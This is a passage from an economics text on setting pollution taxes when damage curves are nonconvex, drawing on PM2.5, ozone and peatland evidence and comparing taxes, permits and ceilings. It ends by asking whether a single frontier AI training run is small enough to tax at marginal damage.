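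An action may also be replaceable, meaning that someone else would soon bring about its effect anyway. Venkatesh examines such cases of pre-emption in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, noting that much of the recent debate has been about whether an action can be too small to make any expected difference. Suppose a rival would build the 2-unit plant if the first firm declined. The plant's incremental harm is 20 if we hold the rival's actions fixed, but the first firm changes almost nothing by holding back. This hardly matters for a tax, because the rival would face the same charge, and a plant worth less than the charge to both firms would not open. It does matter to a firm considering voluntary restraint, and to a government that can tax only its own firms while rivals abroad pay nothing.

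## Measuring whether real damage curves are nonconvex

The curves in the worked examples so far are invented, and economists have long disagreed about whether real damage curves are often nonconvex. In a 1986 survey, Burrows concluded that it was far from clear that harm to producers generally creates nonconvexities that matter. Even where it does, he argued, a tax that leads to only a local optimum may still bring "a significant improvement on the non-policy situation". Baumol and Oates disagreed, calling the problem "no mere theoretical curiosity" in *The Theory of Environmental Policy*.

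Neither side had much empirical evidence. Mallory, who quotes Burrows but reaches the opposite conclusion, wrote in 1988 that there was no empirical analysis, and that Page and Ferejohn had pointed out the same gap 14 years earlier. He argues from water quality that a river becomes unfit for drinking, fishing or canning food once a contaminant passes some limit, and that the limit differs for each use and contaminant. Marginal damage would then peak at every limit, and there could be nearly as many peaks as uses multiplied by contaminants.

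Mallory drew these curves as illustrations and did not estimate them. Some of the peaks may also come from the law rather than from nature. When the Quebec ministry barred farms near Ville Mercier from using their groundwater, the farms' costs jumped at once, even if the risk from drinking the water had risen smoothly.

### How to test the shape of a damage curve

The regulator first estimates harm at several levels of pollution, covering the full range she might choose from. She then fits a straight line and curves that can flatten or jump, and compares how well they fit. Finally, she works out the best outcome under each curve that is consistent with the data.

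Daniels and colleagues (2000) compared three models of how daily deaths vary with levels of particles less than 10 microns across in the 20 largest American cities: a straight line, a smooth curve free to bend, and a threshold model in which particles do no harm below a certain level. They noted that each could have different implications for regulation. A flexible curve nearly always fits the data more closely than a line because it can bend to follow random variation, so researchers usually choose it over the line only if it fits better by more than a set margin.

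The range of the data matters as much as the fit. A regulator who measured harm only at low levels of loading would see no sign that the lake could flip.

Damage that flattens doesn't always make the tax rule fail, so it is essential to work out the best outcome under each curve. The polluters' marginal benefit also falls as pollution rises. If it falls faster than marginal damage at every level, the two can cross only once, and that crossing is the best outcome. There can be several candidate optima only if marginal damage falls faster than marginal benefit over some range.

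### Two curves for fine particles

The best-measured case is fine particles (PM2.5), which are less than 2.5 microns across. In a 2009 follow-up to a large American Cancer Society study, Krewski and colleagues fitted two curves relating people's risk of death to the concentration of particles where they lived. Goodkind, Coggins and Marshall (2014), in *A Spatial Model of Air Pollution*, worked out what each curve would mean for policy.

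If *C* is the concentration in micrograms per cubic metre, the death rate is proportional to exp(0.00583*C*) on one curve and to *C* raised to the power 0.0827 on the other. The first curve is almost straight at ordinary concentrations, while the second flattens as *C* rises. Both put the death rate about 6 per cent higher at 20 micrograms than at 10, but they differ at other concentrations. The table shows how much the death rate falls when the concentration falls by one microgram.

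| Starting concentration | Fall in death rate, near-straight curve | Fall in death rate, flattening curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.58% | 1.83% |
| 10 | 0.58% | 0.87% |
| 20 | 0.58% | 0.42% |
| 50 | 0.58% | 0.17% |
| 100 | 0.58% | 0.08% |

The last two rows go well beyond the concentrations that Goodkind and colleagues studied. Krewski and colleagues found that the flattening curve predicted differences in survival between cities only slightly better than the near-straight one. The US Environmental Protection Agency relied on the near-straight curve when it recommended a tighter standard in 2012.

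To find the best outcome under each curve, Goodkind and colleagues simulated a region of 750 by 500 kilometres, divided into 600 squares. Each square both emits particles and receives them from others. They took the population from part of the American Midwest, but the emissions and the costs of cutting them were artificial. They ran the model 1,000 times with different random draws, starting each time from an average concentration of 12.2 micrograms, weighted by population. These are the median results when every source cuts emissions by the best amount:

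| | Near-straight curve | Flattening curve |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in emissions | 22% | 38% |
| Average concentration afterwards | 10.0 | 8.6 |
| Deaths avoided per year | 4,000 | 8,950 |
| Marginal damage per ton | $34,700 | $55,100 |
| Net benefit | $12.8 billion | $26.5 billion |

If the flattening curve is right, a regulator who relies on the near-straight one will set the tax far too low. The best level of air quality is higher under the flattening curve because each cut in pollution makes the next more valuable, including cuts by other sources whose smoke reaches the same people.

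However, the model appears to have only one candidate optimum. Goodkind and colleagues say the potential for a nonconvexity is very small, because the marginal cost of a source's cuts probably rises faster than their marginal benefit. That comparison treats one source at a time, while cuts at one source raise the marginal benefit of cuts at others. But a rough calculation with the model's average figures supports the same conclusion. If every source cut emissions by one more percentage point from the best outcome, marginal cost would rise by about $1,600 a ton and marginal benefit by only about $500.

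So for a region like this, Burrows was roughly right. The shape of the curve has a large effect on the best tax, but a regulator who adjusts the tax to measured damage should still find the best one. Goodkind and colleagues solved their model in much the same way, repeatedly resetting a separate tax for each source to its latest marginal damage until the figures stopped changing.

### Cleaning up a dirty city or a clean one

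Because the curve flattens, removing a microgram saves between eight and nine times as many lives in a city with 10 micrograms as in one with 100, if the two have the same population and underlying death rate. People in the dirtier city are still worse off, with a death rate about 21 per cent higher because of the particles. Marginal damage is low there because of the harm that earlier units have already done. The curve for chronic lung disease in *Applying Integrated Exposure-Response Functions to PM2.5 Pollution in India* also flattens. The logarithm of the relative risk of death roughly triples between 10 and 20 micrograms but rises by only 7 per cent between 100 and 110.

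Suppose a city with 100 micrograms has 8,000 deaths a year, and removing each microgram costs as much as the city would pay to prevent 15 deaths. (The curve is the flattening one from the table, but the costs are invented.) Removing the first microgram prevents about 7 deaths, so a regulator who compares marginal costs and benefits will not start the clean-up. Removing another microgram becomes worthwhile only at 41 micrograms, and by then the city has spent what it would pay to prevent 885 deaths but has prevented only 569. The clean-up breaks even at about 11 micrograms. At 5 micrograms, it has prevented about 1,756 deaths for what the city would pay to prevent 1,425.

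In this city the local optimum is the current level of pollution, so Burrows's reassurance fails. A regulator using the near-straight curve would not stay there, since cutting the first microgram would prevent about 46 deaths and every later cut would also be worth its cost. The example depends on a constant cost per microgram. If the first cuts were cheap, the regulator would at least make those, and if the last ones were very expensive, the deep clean-up might not be worth its cost.

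Population can matter more than the shape of the curve when a regulator chooses where to cut. Even under the flattening curve, the best policy in Goodkind and colleagues' model cuts emissions by 51 per cent in the most populated tenth of squares and by 22 per cent in the least populated tenth. The sources that do the most harm per ton are almost exactly the same under both curves. Many very polluted cities are also very large, so a ton removed there can still save more lives than a ton removed in a clean town.

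### Whether the flattening is real

Poor data can make a straight-line relation look like a flattening curve. Glasgow, Ramkrishnan and Smith (2024), of the economics consultancy NERA, tested this with simulated people in *Model misspecification, measurement error, and apparent supralinearity in the concentration-response relationship*. They simulated 10,000 men aged 60 in each of 100 cities for 20 years, with fine-particle concentrations between 5 and 20 micrograms per cubic metre. The true relation between concentration and risk was a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They then fitted a flexible curve to the deaths and called it flattening if it was more than 1.2 times as steep over the lower half of concentrations as over the upper half. They also checked whether the curve fitted clearly better than a line.

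In one set of simulations, only some of the particles were toxic. When the toxic share was 75 per cent in the cleanest city and 50 per cent in the dirtiest, the damage curve appeared to flatten in 9 of 10 runs on the slope test, and a curve fitted better than a line in all 10. This happened because dirtier cities had more particles but not proportionately more toxic ones. Another risk that rose less than proportionately with pollution had the same effect.

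Glasgow and colleagues suggest that poverty might be such a risk, since poorer Americans tend to live in dirtier air and have more heart disease for other reasons. Their results support this only if the extra risk from poverty rises less than proportionally with pollution. In their simulations, risks that rose more than proportionally generally bent the curve the other way.

Errors in measuring pollution could also bias the curve in either direction. When the errors were larger in dirty cities, at about 10 per cent of the true concentration, the curve shifted towards flattening in about 40 per cent of runs. When they were larger in clean cities, the curve shifted away from flattening, which could hide real flattening. This happened in more than half of runs with small errors and in nearly all runs with bigger ones.

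The simulations show that false flattening is possible, but they don't show that the published estimates are wrong. However, there is evidence that some particles do more harm than others. *Carbonaceous Components Underlying Wildfire Smoke PM2.5-Associated Mortality in Older U.S. Adults* associates each extra microgram of wildfire smoke with a 3.2 per cent higher death rate, compared with 0.9 per cent for other fine particles. If such differences explain the flattening, a tax on total particles targets the wrong thing, much like Plott's tax on the factory's product.

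Several other studies published since mid-2025 find some flattening:

- In *The potential role of dietary patterns in modifying the association*, older people in Hong Kong in the middle third of exposure had a death rate 31 per cent higher than those in the lowest third. In the highest third it was 30 per cent higher, so the extra pollution seemed to add nothing.
- *Short-term associations between ambient air pollution and cardiovascular disease mortality* looks at deaths soon after exposure in the Chinese city of Nanning. The risk rises steeply at first and more slowly above about 50 micrograms.
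- *Low-Level PM2.5 Exposure and Mortality in the Medicare Cohort* recounts earlier findings by Di and colleagues on older Americans. Each extra 10 micrograms went with a death rate 7 per cent higher overall, but 14 per cent higher when they counted only the years below 12 micrograms.

*Expert perspectives on exposure-response functions for urban health policy*, a review of expert opinion, is more cautious. It reports that the curve at low concentrations is nearly straight in American studies and flattens in European and Canadian ones. Analysing the three sets of data in the same way narrowed the differences only slightly. Chance, differences between populations, the mixture of particles and statistical methods could all be responsible. No study has established a threshold below which particles are harmless, and the experts think the evidence is not yet strong enough to stop assuming a straight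 line when estimating health effects.

The gap Mallory complained of has therefore closed for fine particles, but the answer depends on how dirty the air is. Goodkind and colleagues see little doubt that the curve flattens at very high concentrations. The dispute is mainly about the cleaner air of rich countries, where the curve's shape affects how strict a standard should be but probably does not create a second optimum. The trap in the dirty-city example is most plausible where the air is worst.

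One way to settle the dispute is to find pollution that varies for reasons unrelated to who lives where. Molitor's *A Causal Concentration-Response Function for Air Pollution* describes a design that uses wildfire smoke, tracked through satellite records of daily plumes over the United States from 2007 to 2017. Because the plumes vary in intensity, the design can compare a town with itself at several levels of pollution.

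### Smog and the chemistry of ozone

Damage can be nonconvex even if health responds linearly to pollution, because the concentration of pollution in the air may not respond linearly to emissions. Repetto (1987) used smog control as the case study in *The policy implications of non-convex environmental damages*, a year before Mallory wrote that no empirical analysis existed.

Ozone near the ground forms when sunlight acts on nitrogen oxides, mostly from burning fuel, and on vapours from petrol, solvents and plants. The reaction needs nitrogen oxides, but freshly emitted nitric oxide also destroys ozone, and a large excess of nitrogen dioxide removes the molecules that keep the reaction going. Ozone therefore rises with nitrogen oxides up to a point and then falls. In a city past that point, a moderate cut in nitrogen oxides can raise ozone levels.

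Suppose a city emits 100 units of nitrogen oxides, and emissions of *n* units produce ozone that does damage of *n*(120 − *n*). Damage is 2,000 at 100 units, peaks at 3,600 at 60 units, and falls back to 2,000 at 20 units. Marginal damage at 100 units is −80, so the Pigouvian rule would have the regulator pay polluters 80 for each extra unit. If each unit costs 10 to remove, cutting to 60 units leaves the city 2,000 worse off, cutting to 10 breaks even, and cutting to zero leaves it 1,000 better off. A regulator who tried a 40 per cent cut, measured the result correctly and gave up would miss that gain.

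Pappin (2015), in slides on air pollution in Canada, counts deaths from nitrogen dioxide as well as ozone. The estimates imply that each extra part per billion raises deaths by about 0.26 per cent for ozone and 0.59 per cent for nitrogen dioxide. An emissions cut that lowers nitrogen dioxide by one part per billion would still save lives unless it raised ozone by more than about 2.3 parts per billion. A negative marginal damage is therefore less likely when the regulator counts both gases.

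Pappin's method is close to the test described earlier. It estimates the benefit of removing one more ton of nitrogen oxides at 2007 emissions, then again after cuts of 50 and 85 per cent, to show whether the benefit changes as emissions fall. *Health benefits of reducing NOx emissions* (Pappin, Hakami and colleagues, 2016) adds evidence from recent health studies that the logarithm of nitrogen dioxide concentration predicts the risk of death better than concentration itself, so the curve relating risk to concentration also flattens at higher concentrations. Both the chemistry and the health response can therefore make deep cuts worth more per ton than shallow ones.

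### Peatland and the farmer's side of the curve

*Land Development and Pigouvian Taxes* assumes that the harm is convex, as most of the literature does, and locates the nonconvexity in the farmer's profits. Farmers have to drain peat to farm it, and deeper drainage allows more valuable crops. Grass needs a water table about 50 centimetres down, maize and small grains about 75, and vegetables up to 100. Using Swiss data, Goetz and Zilberman found that each further step in depth added more to profit than the one before, so the farmer earns the most by draining as deeply as possible.

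Drained peat rots and sinks by 1 to 4 centimetres a year in central western Europe. Each centimetre lost releases 300 to 1,200 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, while even permanent grassland can take up only about 500 kilograms per hectare a year. Much of the nitrogen that plants don't take up reaches groundwater and rivers. In one set of measurements under farmed peat, nitrogen reached six times the European limit for drinking water.

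The regulator can face several candidate optima only if profit bends upward more sharply than harm. Suppose that draining to 50, 75 and 100 centimetres earns the farmer 10, 20 and 35, and causes harm of 4, 10 and 28. Harm bends more sharply here, and the best depth is 75, with a net gain of 10. But no charge proportional to depth will lead the farmer to choose it. The farmer gains 10 by going from 50 to 75 and 15 by going from 75 to 100, so a charge high enough to stop the last step would also stop the one before. At any charge below 8.75 for each 25 centimetres, the farmer drains to 100, and above that he doesn't drain at all.

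If harm at 100 centimetres is only 18, the deepest drainage is best and the farmer chooses it without any tax. A tax could even make society worse off. The last 25 centimetres add 8 of harm, so the Pigouvian rate is 8 for each 25 centimetres, and the farmer pays 32 of his 35 in tax. If the drains also cost him 5 a year, he gives up farming, although the land would have been worth 12 a year to society after subtracting the harm and the cost of the drains. A regulator would not find either problem by measuring the damage curve alone, and so also has to estimate how polluters' profits change with the level of harm.

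## Choosing an instrument when marginal damage is the wrong guide

A regulator can still use a tax after one of the checks has failed, but she can't find the right rate by measuring marginal damage at the current outcome. She needs information about outcomes far from it. The options differ mainly in how much of that information she has to gather herself and how much she can learn from the polluters' choices.

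### Setting the target first

The most direct approach is for the regulator to compare the total benefits and harms of each candidate outcome, pick the best as her target, and then set a charge that gets polluters there. If pollution stays above the target, she raises the charge. To adjust the charge, she only has to measure pollution, which is much easier than valuing the damage. Baumol and Oates recommended this way of setting the charge in 1971, although they expected governments to choose the target by rough judgement.

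A uniform charge also keeps down the total cost of cutting emissions. Suppose two factories emit 100 units each and the target is to remove a total of 80 units. The cost of removing one more unit is *x* at the first factory after it has removed *x* units, and 3*x* at the second. If each removes 40 units, the total cost is 3,200. A charge of 60 leads the first to remove 60 and the second 20, at a total cost of 2,400. Baumol and Oates prove that no other division is cheaper, provided that firms minimise their costs. This holds even for firms that pursue sales or growth rather than maximum profit. They cite an estimate by Kneese and Bower that uniform charges would have reached one water-quality standard at about half the cost of direct controls.

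The fixed tax of 0.50 on metal that moved the valley from smelting to vegetables was a charge of this kind. Near a threshold, the regulator should start with a charge that is too high and lower it. If she starts low and raises it, as Baumol and Oates suggest, her first attempt may kill the fish.

The least-cost proof requires that each further unit cost a polluter at least as much to remove as the one before, a condition Baumol and Oates mention only in a footnote. Suppose instead a factory's first unit costs 40 to remove and the cost falls steadily to zero at the hundredth, so that removing all 100 costs 2,000. The factory removes nothing at any tax below 20 and everything at any tax above 20, so no tax will get it to remove half. *Second-Best Environmental Policy and Nonconvexities* finds that in this situation taxes may give wrong incentives where tradable permits do not, and that even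 when a tax works, its rate should follow average rather than marginal clean-up cost. With ten such factories and a target of 500 units, the regulator can issue 500 permits. At a price of 20, five factories clean up completely and five buy 100 permits each. A tax of 20 would leave all ten indifferent, so any number of them might clean up.

### Charging for the whole harm

Under a flat tax, a polluter can pay far more or far less than the harm its emissions cause, so Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, propose a tax bill equal to that harm. The rate on each unit is the marginal damage of that unit, so it varies with emissions much as income tax rates vary with income. The polluter keeps its own benefit minus the harm it does to others, which is also society's net benefit, so the polluter's best choice is also best for society.

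Later work responded to a view that many economists had taken from Martin Weitzman's 1974 article *Prices vs. Quantities*. Weitzman compared a tax with a limit when the regulator doesn't know the polluters' costs. He found that the limit is better when marginal damage is steeper than marginal benefit, and the tax is better when it is flatter. Suppose marginal damage is 3*e*, where *e* is emissions, and a factory's marginal benefit is equally likely to be 80 − *e* or 120 − *e*. Only the factory knows which. The best emissions level is 20 units in the first case and 30 in the second. The best limit is 25 units, which gives a net benefit 50 below the best possible in either case. The best flat tax is 75 per unit, which leads the factory to emit 5 units in the first case and 45 in the second, and gives a net benefit 450 below the best possible in either case.

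Kaplow and Shavell reply that this depends entirely on the tax being a fixed flat rate, an assumption for which they find little justification in the literature. If the factory's tax bill equals the whole harm, 1.5*e*², it emits 20 or 30 units as appropriate and there is no shortfall. To set this schedule, the regulator only has to know the harm, but to choose the best limit or flat rate she also has to know the range of possible costs.

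Their model assumes that marginal harm rises, but with a single polluter the argument holds without that assumption. A flat tax of 30 left the factory whose smoke did the most marginal damage at 25 units, and less after that, producing 70 units. If it instead pays for the whole harm, it owes 3,825 at 70 units and keeps 725, while at 20 units it owes 800 and keeps 1,000, so it moves to 20 units without the regulator comparing anything. The factory with a yearly cost of 2,000, which a flat tax of 50 drove out of business, would owe only 1,250 and stay open. The river factory would owe nothing up to 40 units and 3,000 beyond that, so it would stop at 40.

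In these cases the polluter compares the totals, but it uses the regulator's figures for harm. If the regulator values the fish at 1,700 when they are worth 3,000, the factory emits 100 units and kills them, because that leaves it 3,300 instead of 3,200. She still has to value clean rivers and clean air that nobody may have seen for decades.

The regulator doesn't have to be certain of the harm. Kaplow and Shavell imagine a benevolent ruler who knows the polluter's costs but is as unsure of the harm as the regulator is. The ruler would minimise the sum of clean-up cost and expected harm. A polluter charged the expected harm minimises the same sum, so the regulator does as well as the ruler without knowing the costs. A limit can't do better, because it is itself a schedule that charges nothing up to the limit and a prohibitive amount beyond it. Kaplow and Shavell assume that costs and harm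 are unrelated, which seems reasonable for most pollutants.

For the river with the uncertain threshold, the best amount of waste depends on the firms' capacity. If a single firm produces all the waste and pays the expected damage, it stops at about 83 units when its capacity is 150 and accepts the loss of the river when its capacity is 200, so the regulator doesn't need to know the capacity.

#### When several polluters share the harm

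The advantage shrinks as the number of polluters grows. Each polluter's bill then depends on what the others emit, which it won't know until the end of the period. Kaplow and Shavell expect firms to learn to predict total emissions, as they predict next week's input prices. They also note that each of many small firms would in effect face a flat rate equal to marginal damage at the total level of emissions. But that is the ordinary Pigouvian tax, which is consistent with all three of the valley's outcomes.

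For a few large polluters, the natural rule is the one Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) state for liability and fines: each party pays for the damage it adds. When three indivisible projects share a limit of 10 units, those already running pay nothing, and any project that would break the limit pays a ruinous amount. The rule can therefore support the two small projects, which no price per unit could do. But it supports the large project alone equally well, so it does not determine which of the two outcomes results.

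### Moving polluters and victims apart

Sometimes the regulator can change where the harm falls. Copeland and Taylor cite *Spreading versus Concentrating Damages* (Helfand and Rubin, 1994), a study of environmental policy under nonconvexity, for the point that policy should in many cases concentrate damage in one place.

Suppose a town has 100 units of smoke to place and two laundries. Each laundry loses 2 for every unit of smoke it receives, until it closes at 50 units and loses nothing more. If the smoke is split evenly, both close and the town loses 200. If it all goes beside one laundry, the town loses 100. If *s* units of smoke in a neighbourhood instead did *s*²/2 of damage, an even split would be better, with a loss of 2,500 rather than 5,000. When damage starts only above a threshold, the better choice depends on the total amount of pollution. If two rivers can absorb 40 units each,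 the regulator should split 80 units between them, but should sacrifice one river to save the other if there are 160.

Separating whole industries can bring larger gains. Two valleys like the earlier one, each with half its workers in metal, make 100 units of metal and 66.7 of vegetables between them. If one valley only smelts and the other only farms, they make 100 of each.

A tax that follows local marginal damage pushes polluters in the right direction, because it charges nothing for smoke near a laundry that has already closed. But it sends smoke to whichever place is already dirty, which may be the wrong place for it. It can also cause sudden changes. *Environmental Policy When Market Structure and Plant Locations are Endogenous* models two firms that choose how many plants to run and in which of two regions. At critical levels of policy, a small change makes a firm open, close or relocate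 a plant, and a region's pollution jumps. Zoning is more predictable, but the regulator must know where the pollution travels and what moving would cost.

Separation does nothing about a pollutant that spreads everywhere, such as carbon dioxide, and it works less well for one that drifts across borders, such as sulphur. Copeland and Taylor cite an estimate that sulphur emissions do $30 billion of damage a year to Europe's forests. Concentrating pollution in one place can lower the total harm and still be unfair to the people who live there unless somebody compensates them.

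### Combining prices with quantities

Murty adapts a scheme from Foley that combines market prices with a vote on quantity. An agency acting for consumers proposes a total level of pollution, sells that many rights to polluters at the market price and shares out the proceeds. The proposal stands unless there is another, at the same prices, that every consumer prefers. Murty proves that any equilibrium is efficient even when victims' production is nonconvex, because if a better outcome existed, the agency could propose payments that would make everyone vote for it.

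The words "at the same prices" cause trouble in the town with the foundry and the laundry. Suppose the residents own the laundry and each right sells for 2. If they sell 20 rights, they receive 40 and the laundry earns 60. At the same price, 2,000 rights would bring in 4,000 if they could all be sold, so every resident would vote to sell that many, although the foundry would buy only 20. No proposal survives such a vote, which is Starrett's problem with the voters in the laundry's place. Murty's theorem applies to equilibria that exist but doesn't guarantee that one exists.

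Murty recognises part of the difficulty. Under some assumptions about polluters and consumers, an efficient outcome is guaranteed to be an equilibrium only if the level of pollution is already fixed and people vote only on how to share the money. Somebody must therefore set the level at 20 units, by comparing the total of 110 there with the total of 90 at 60 units. Voters could make that comparison themselves if each proposal described its actual consequences, including the lower price that extra rights would fetch.

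The scheme also needs payments tailored to each person, and people have reason to misstate what clean air is worth to them. Murty leaves this incentive problem to later work. She sees some resemblance between the scheme and proposals by Bradford and Guesnerie for an international agency that would use members' contributions to buy cuts in greenhouse gases.

#### A charge with a ceiling

Oates and Baumol combine the two signals in a way that a regulator could use more easily. Their ceiling on emissions can protect a river whose threshold the regulator knows, and it can also be a standby measure that applies only in bad conditions. Suppose the river absorbs 80 units in a normal year but only 40 in a drought, which comes one year in ten. The factory's marginal benefit is 100 − *e*, and the regulator can't change the tax from year to year. A tax of 60 keeps the fish alive every year, and the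 factory's annual benefit is 3,200. A tax of 20, with a limit of 40 units in droughts, also keeps them alive, and the average annual benefit is 4,640.

Oates and Baumol argue that taxes may work too slowly in an emergency. Kaplow and Shavell don't see why telling firms to cut emissions would be any faster than telling them about a higher tax. They have a point about speed, but an enforceable ceiling on emissions still has an advantage near a threshold, because the regulator needn't predict how much firms will cut in response to a tax.

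### Issuing tradable permits

Permits fix the total and let polluters divide it among themselves. They suit a known threshold for the same reason that a ceiling does.

A regulator who uses tradable permits must still decide how many to issue. Crone (1983), in *Transferable Discharge Permits and the Control of Stationary Source Air Pollution*, gives an example in which pollution makes production nonconvex for firms that don't pollute, and those firms can also trade permits. The example has no unique equilibrium. The outcome depends on the number of permits issued and may not be the best level of pollution. Crone concludes that permits are efficient only in the sense that they maintain a given level of pollution at the lowest cost.

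Suppose the regulator sells pollution permits beside the foundry, and the laundry may buy some and leave them unused. With 10 permits, the foundry uses them all, for a total value of 107.5. With any number from 20 to 50, the laundry buys those beyond 20 at a price of 2, which gives the best outcome, worth 110. With 60 permits, no price clears the market, just as when the laundry could sell up to 60 rights.

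Kaplow and Shavell suggest that the regulator adjust the number of permits, issuing more when the permit price is above marginal damage and withdrawing some when it is below. They warn in a footnote that this may stop at a local optimum when damage is nonconvex. With the first factory and its humped damage curve, a regulator who starts with 60 permits sees a price of 40 and marginal damage of 30. She issues more until there are 70, the same local optimum at which the adjusted tax stopped.

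Their other design gives each permit its own usage fee. The first permit's fee equals the harm from the first unit, the second's equals the harm from the second, and so on. When marginal harm rises, firms use the cheap permits first and the scheme reaches the best outcome. When marginal harm rises and then falls, firms use the permits out of order, because those meant for the last units are also cheap. If the regulator issues 100 such permits to the same factory, the factory uses the 57 or so with the lowest fees. Net benefit is then about 650, close to the worst point between the two local optima. To prevent this, the regulator would have to require firms to use the permits in order.

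Trading permits between places at ratios set by each source's marginal damage has a similar weakness. *Efficient Pollution Regulation*, a comment on one such proposal, points out that the proposal's own estimates show negative marginal damage from nitrogen oxides in many heavily populated counties. Suppose an extra unit lowers damage by 80 in a city and raises it by 20 in the countryside. A trade that keeps total damage constant would let a rural plant emit four more units for every extra unit in the city, so both places would emit more. Deep cuts might clean the city's air, but every early step toward them would look harmful.

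### Permission for single large projects

When a regulator knows the harm from one large plant, charging the owner for the incremental harm is enough, and she doesn't need to know what the plant is worth. Requiring permission is useful where such a charge fails. It fails when the harm is more than the owner could pay, since a firm with assets of 500 treats a bill of 3,000 as a bill of 500. It also fails when several projects compete for the same limited capacity.

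With the three projects, the regulator has to see all the applications before anyone builds, then approve the best combination. She also needs to know the benefits, which applicants have an incentive to exaggerate. One remedy is to charge each approved project what its presence costs the other applicants. Without the first small project, the others could achieve 60 by building the large one. With it, they get 45 from the second small project, so the first owes 15. The second owes 15 for the same reason. If the owner of the large project claimed it was worth 100, it would win, but the owner would owe 90 for something worth 60. This charge compares each project with the best plan that excludes it, whereas the earlier rule held the other projects fixed, and this difference determines which projects are selected. A project that nobody had thought of when the regulator made her choice can still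 arrive too late.

Direct controls also have drawbacks. Oates and Baumol describe enforcement as often erratic and dependent on how vigorous the agency is and how severe the courts are. A quota also gives a polluter no reason to pollute less than it allows, even when doing so would cost almost nothing. They see the main attraction of direct controls as certainty, which matters most when the threat is grave and time is short.

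Oates and Baumol see a strong case for banning outright pollutants that build up and don't break down, such as DDT. Any steady flow keeps adding to the stock and may eventually carry it past every threshold, so a lower flow only delays the damage. The case is weaker if the activity will end by itself before the stock reaches a dangerous level. They also allow for a gradual phase-out where a sudden stop would be expensive.

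### Which instrument fits which failure

| Failed check | Instruments that fit | What the regulator must know | What they leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage levels off, one polluter | Bill for the whole harm | Harm at every level, including clean conditions | Errors in valuing a distant outcome |
| Damage levels off, many polluters | Target chosen by total comparison, then a fixed charge or permits; separation | Total benefit and harm of each candidate; where the pollution goes | Who bears concentrated harm |
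| Several candidate optima | Target chosen by total comparison, then a fixed charge held until the economy arrives | Total value of each candidate | Losses on the way |
| Threshold at a known level | Permits, or a charge with a ceiling | Where the threshold lies and whether it moves | Whether protecting the river is worthwhile |
| Threshold at an uncertain level | Bill for expected harm (one polluter); charge with a ceiling (many) | The chance of crossing at each level, and the loss | Where to set the ceiling, if there are many polluters |
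| One large action | Bill for incremental harm; permission if the owner couldn't pay | Harm with and without the action | Replaceable actions |
| Several large actions under one limit | Joint permission for the best combination | Benefit and pollution of every project | Projects that arrive later |
| Clean-up costs that fall with each unit | Permits | The target | Targets that need a factory to clean up only in part |

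## Is one frontier training run a marginal contribution to AI risk?

A company trains a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, by running a program on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The program adjusts billions of the model's numerical settings to fit the training data. A frontier training run is meant to produce a model at least as capable as the best existing ones. If someone used the model to break into a hospital's computers, the harm would fall on people who had no part in training it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists the risks of rapid frontier development among the costs that AI developers shift onto others.

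A Pigouvian tax on training would suit this externality if each run added a small amount of risk, in proportion to something a regulator could measure. That depends on how large a run is, whether risk rises in proportion to its compute, whether one run can be pivotal, and whether another developer would soon have done the same thing. Nobody has measured the risk directly. Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is about what models can do, but the harm also depends on who can use them and how well others protect themselves.

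### Is the run small?

A frontier training run is expensive, but it is a modest part of its developer's spending. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), an article from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, puts the cost of training xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 at about $500 million. It puts OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* adds, based on media reports, that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than to training finished models or running them for customers.

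A tax set at marginal damage, though, requires the run to be small compared with what everyone else is doing, and very few developers work at the frontier. A commenter on Sammet and Wale's 2023 proposal to tax the training of large models guessed that fewer than five firms had a realistic chance of being the first to build artificial general intelligence, and that no more than about 20 could meaningfully advance broad AI capabilities.

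More recent figures are close to that guess. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests of skills such as coding and mathematics, into one score. In Epoch AI's table with data to June 2026, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have models scoring above 155. Four more developers, Meta and the Chinese firms Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot, have models between 150 and 155. The index covers 168 models released since the start of 2023. Only 18 models, including GPT-4, have held the top score since GPT-4's release.

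We can measure the size of a record-setting run by how much it raised the top score. GPT-5 took the lead in August 2025 with a score of 150, and GPT-5.5 Pro took it in April 2026 with 161, so the record rose at about 16 points a year. In Epoch's table, each new record over that period added between about half a point and 3.4 points. At that rate, one run moved the frontier forward by between less than two weeks and about eleven weeks. The step sizes are uncertain, since Epoch's range for GPT-5.5 Pro alone is 158 to 170.

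A tax can still work reasonably well when one decision accounts for eleven weeks of progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the damage done by one more index point doubles every 16 points. The largest step would then raise marginal damage by about 16 per cent, and a charge set beforehand would fall short of the run's harm by about 8 per cent. The plant that added 2 units of emissions to 4 caused an error about three times as large. The size of a run is therefore a fairly minor problem if damage rises smoothly with capability. It becomes a serious one if damage has a threshold, or if the regulator charges for something other than the points the run adds.

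### Does risk rise in proportion to compute?

Charging for index points would be hard because a developer doesn't know a model's score until after the run. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a run uses, is easier to count. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, but the relation is too loose to use compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk.

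GPT-5 is the clearest example. OpenAI had used about 100 times more compute for each whole-numbered GPT generation than for the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that another such step would have taken about 10²⁷ operations for the first stage of training alone. Epoch's rough estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵, about a fifteenth of that. Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, the model it replaced, although GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks such as coding and search.

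Epoch's explanation concerns how developers divide compute between two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In post-training, developers teach it to do particular things well, such as working through a problem step by step. Until recently, most developers spent about 100 times more compute on pre-training than on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make post-training much more useful. Epoch estimates that these methods let a developer use about a tenth of the pre-training compute and still get the same performance. In its example, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would now need only $20 million and $2 million.

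OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch argues that the company lacked the time, experiments and data to do so under pressure from competitors. Larger runs can also disappoint. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

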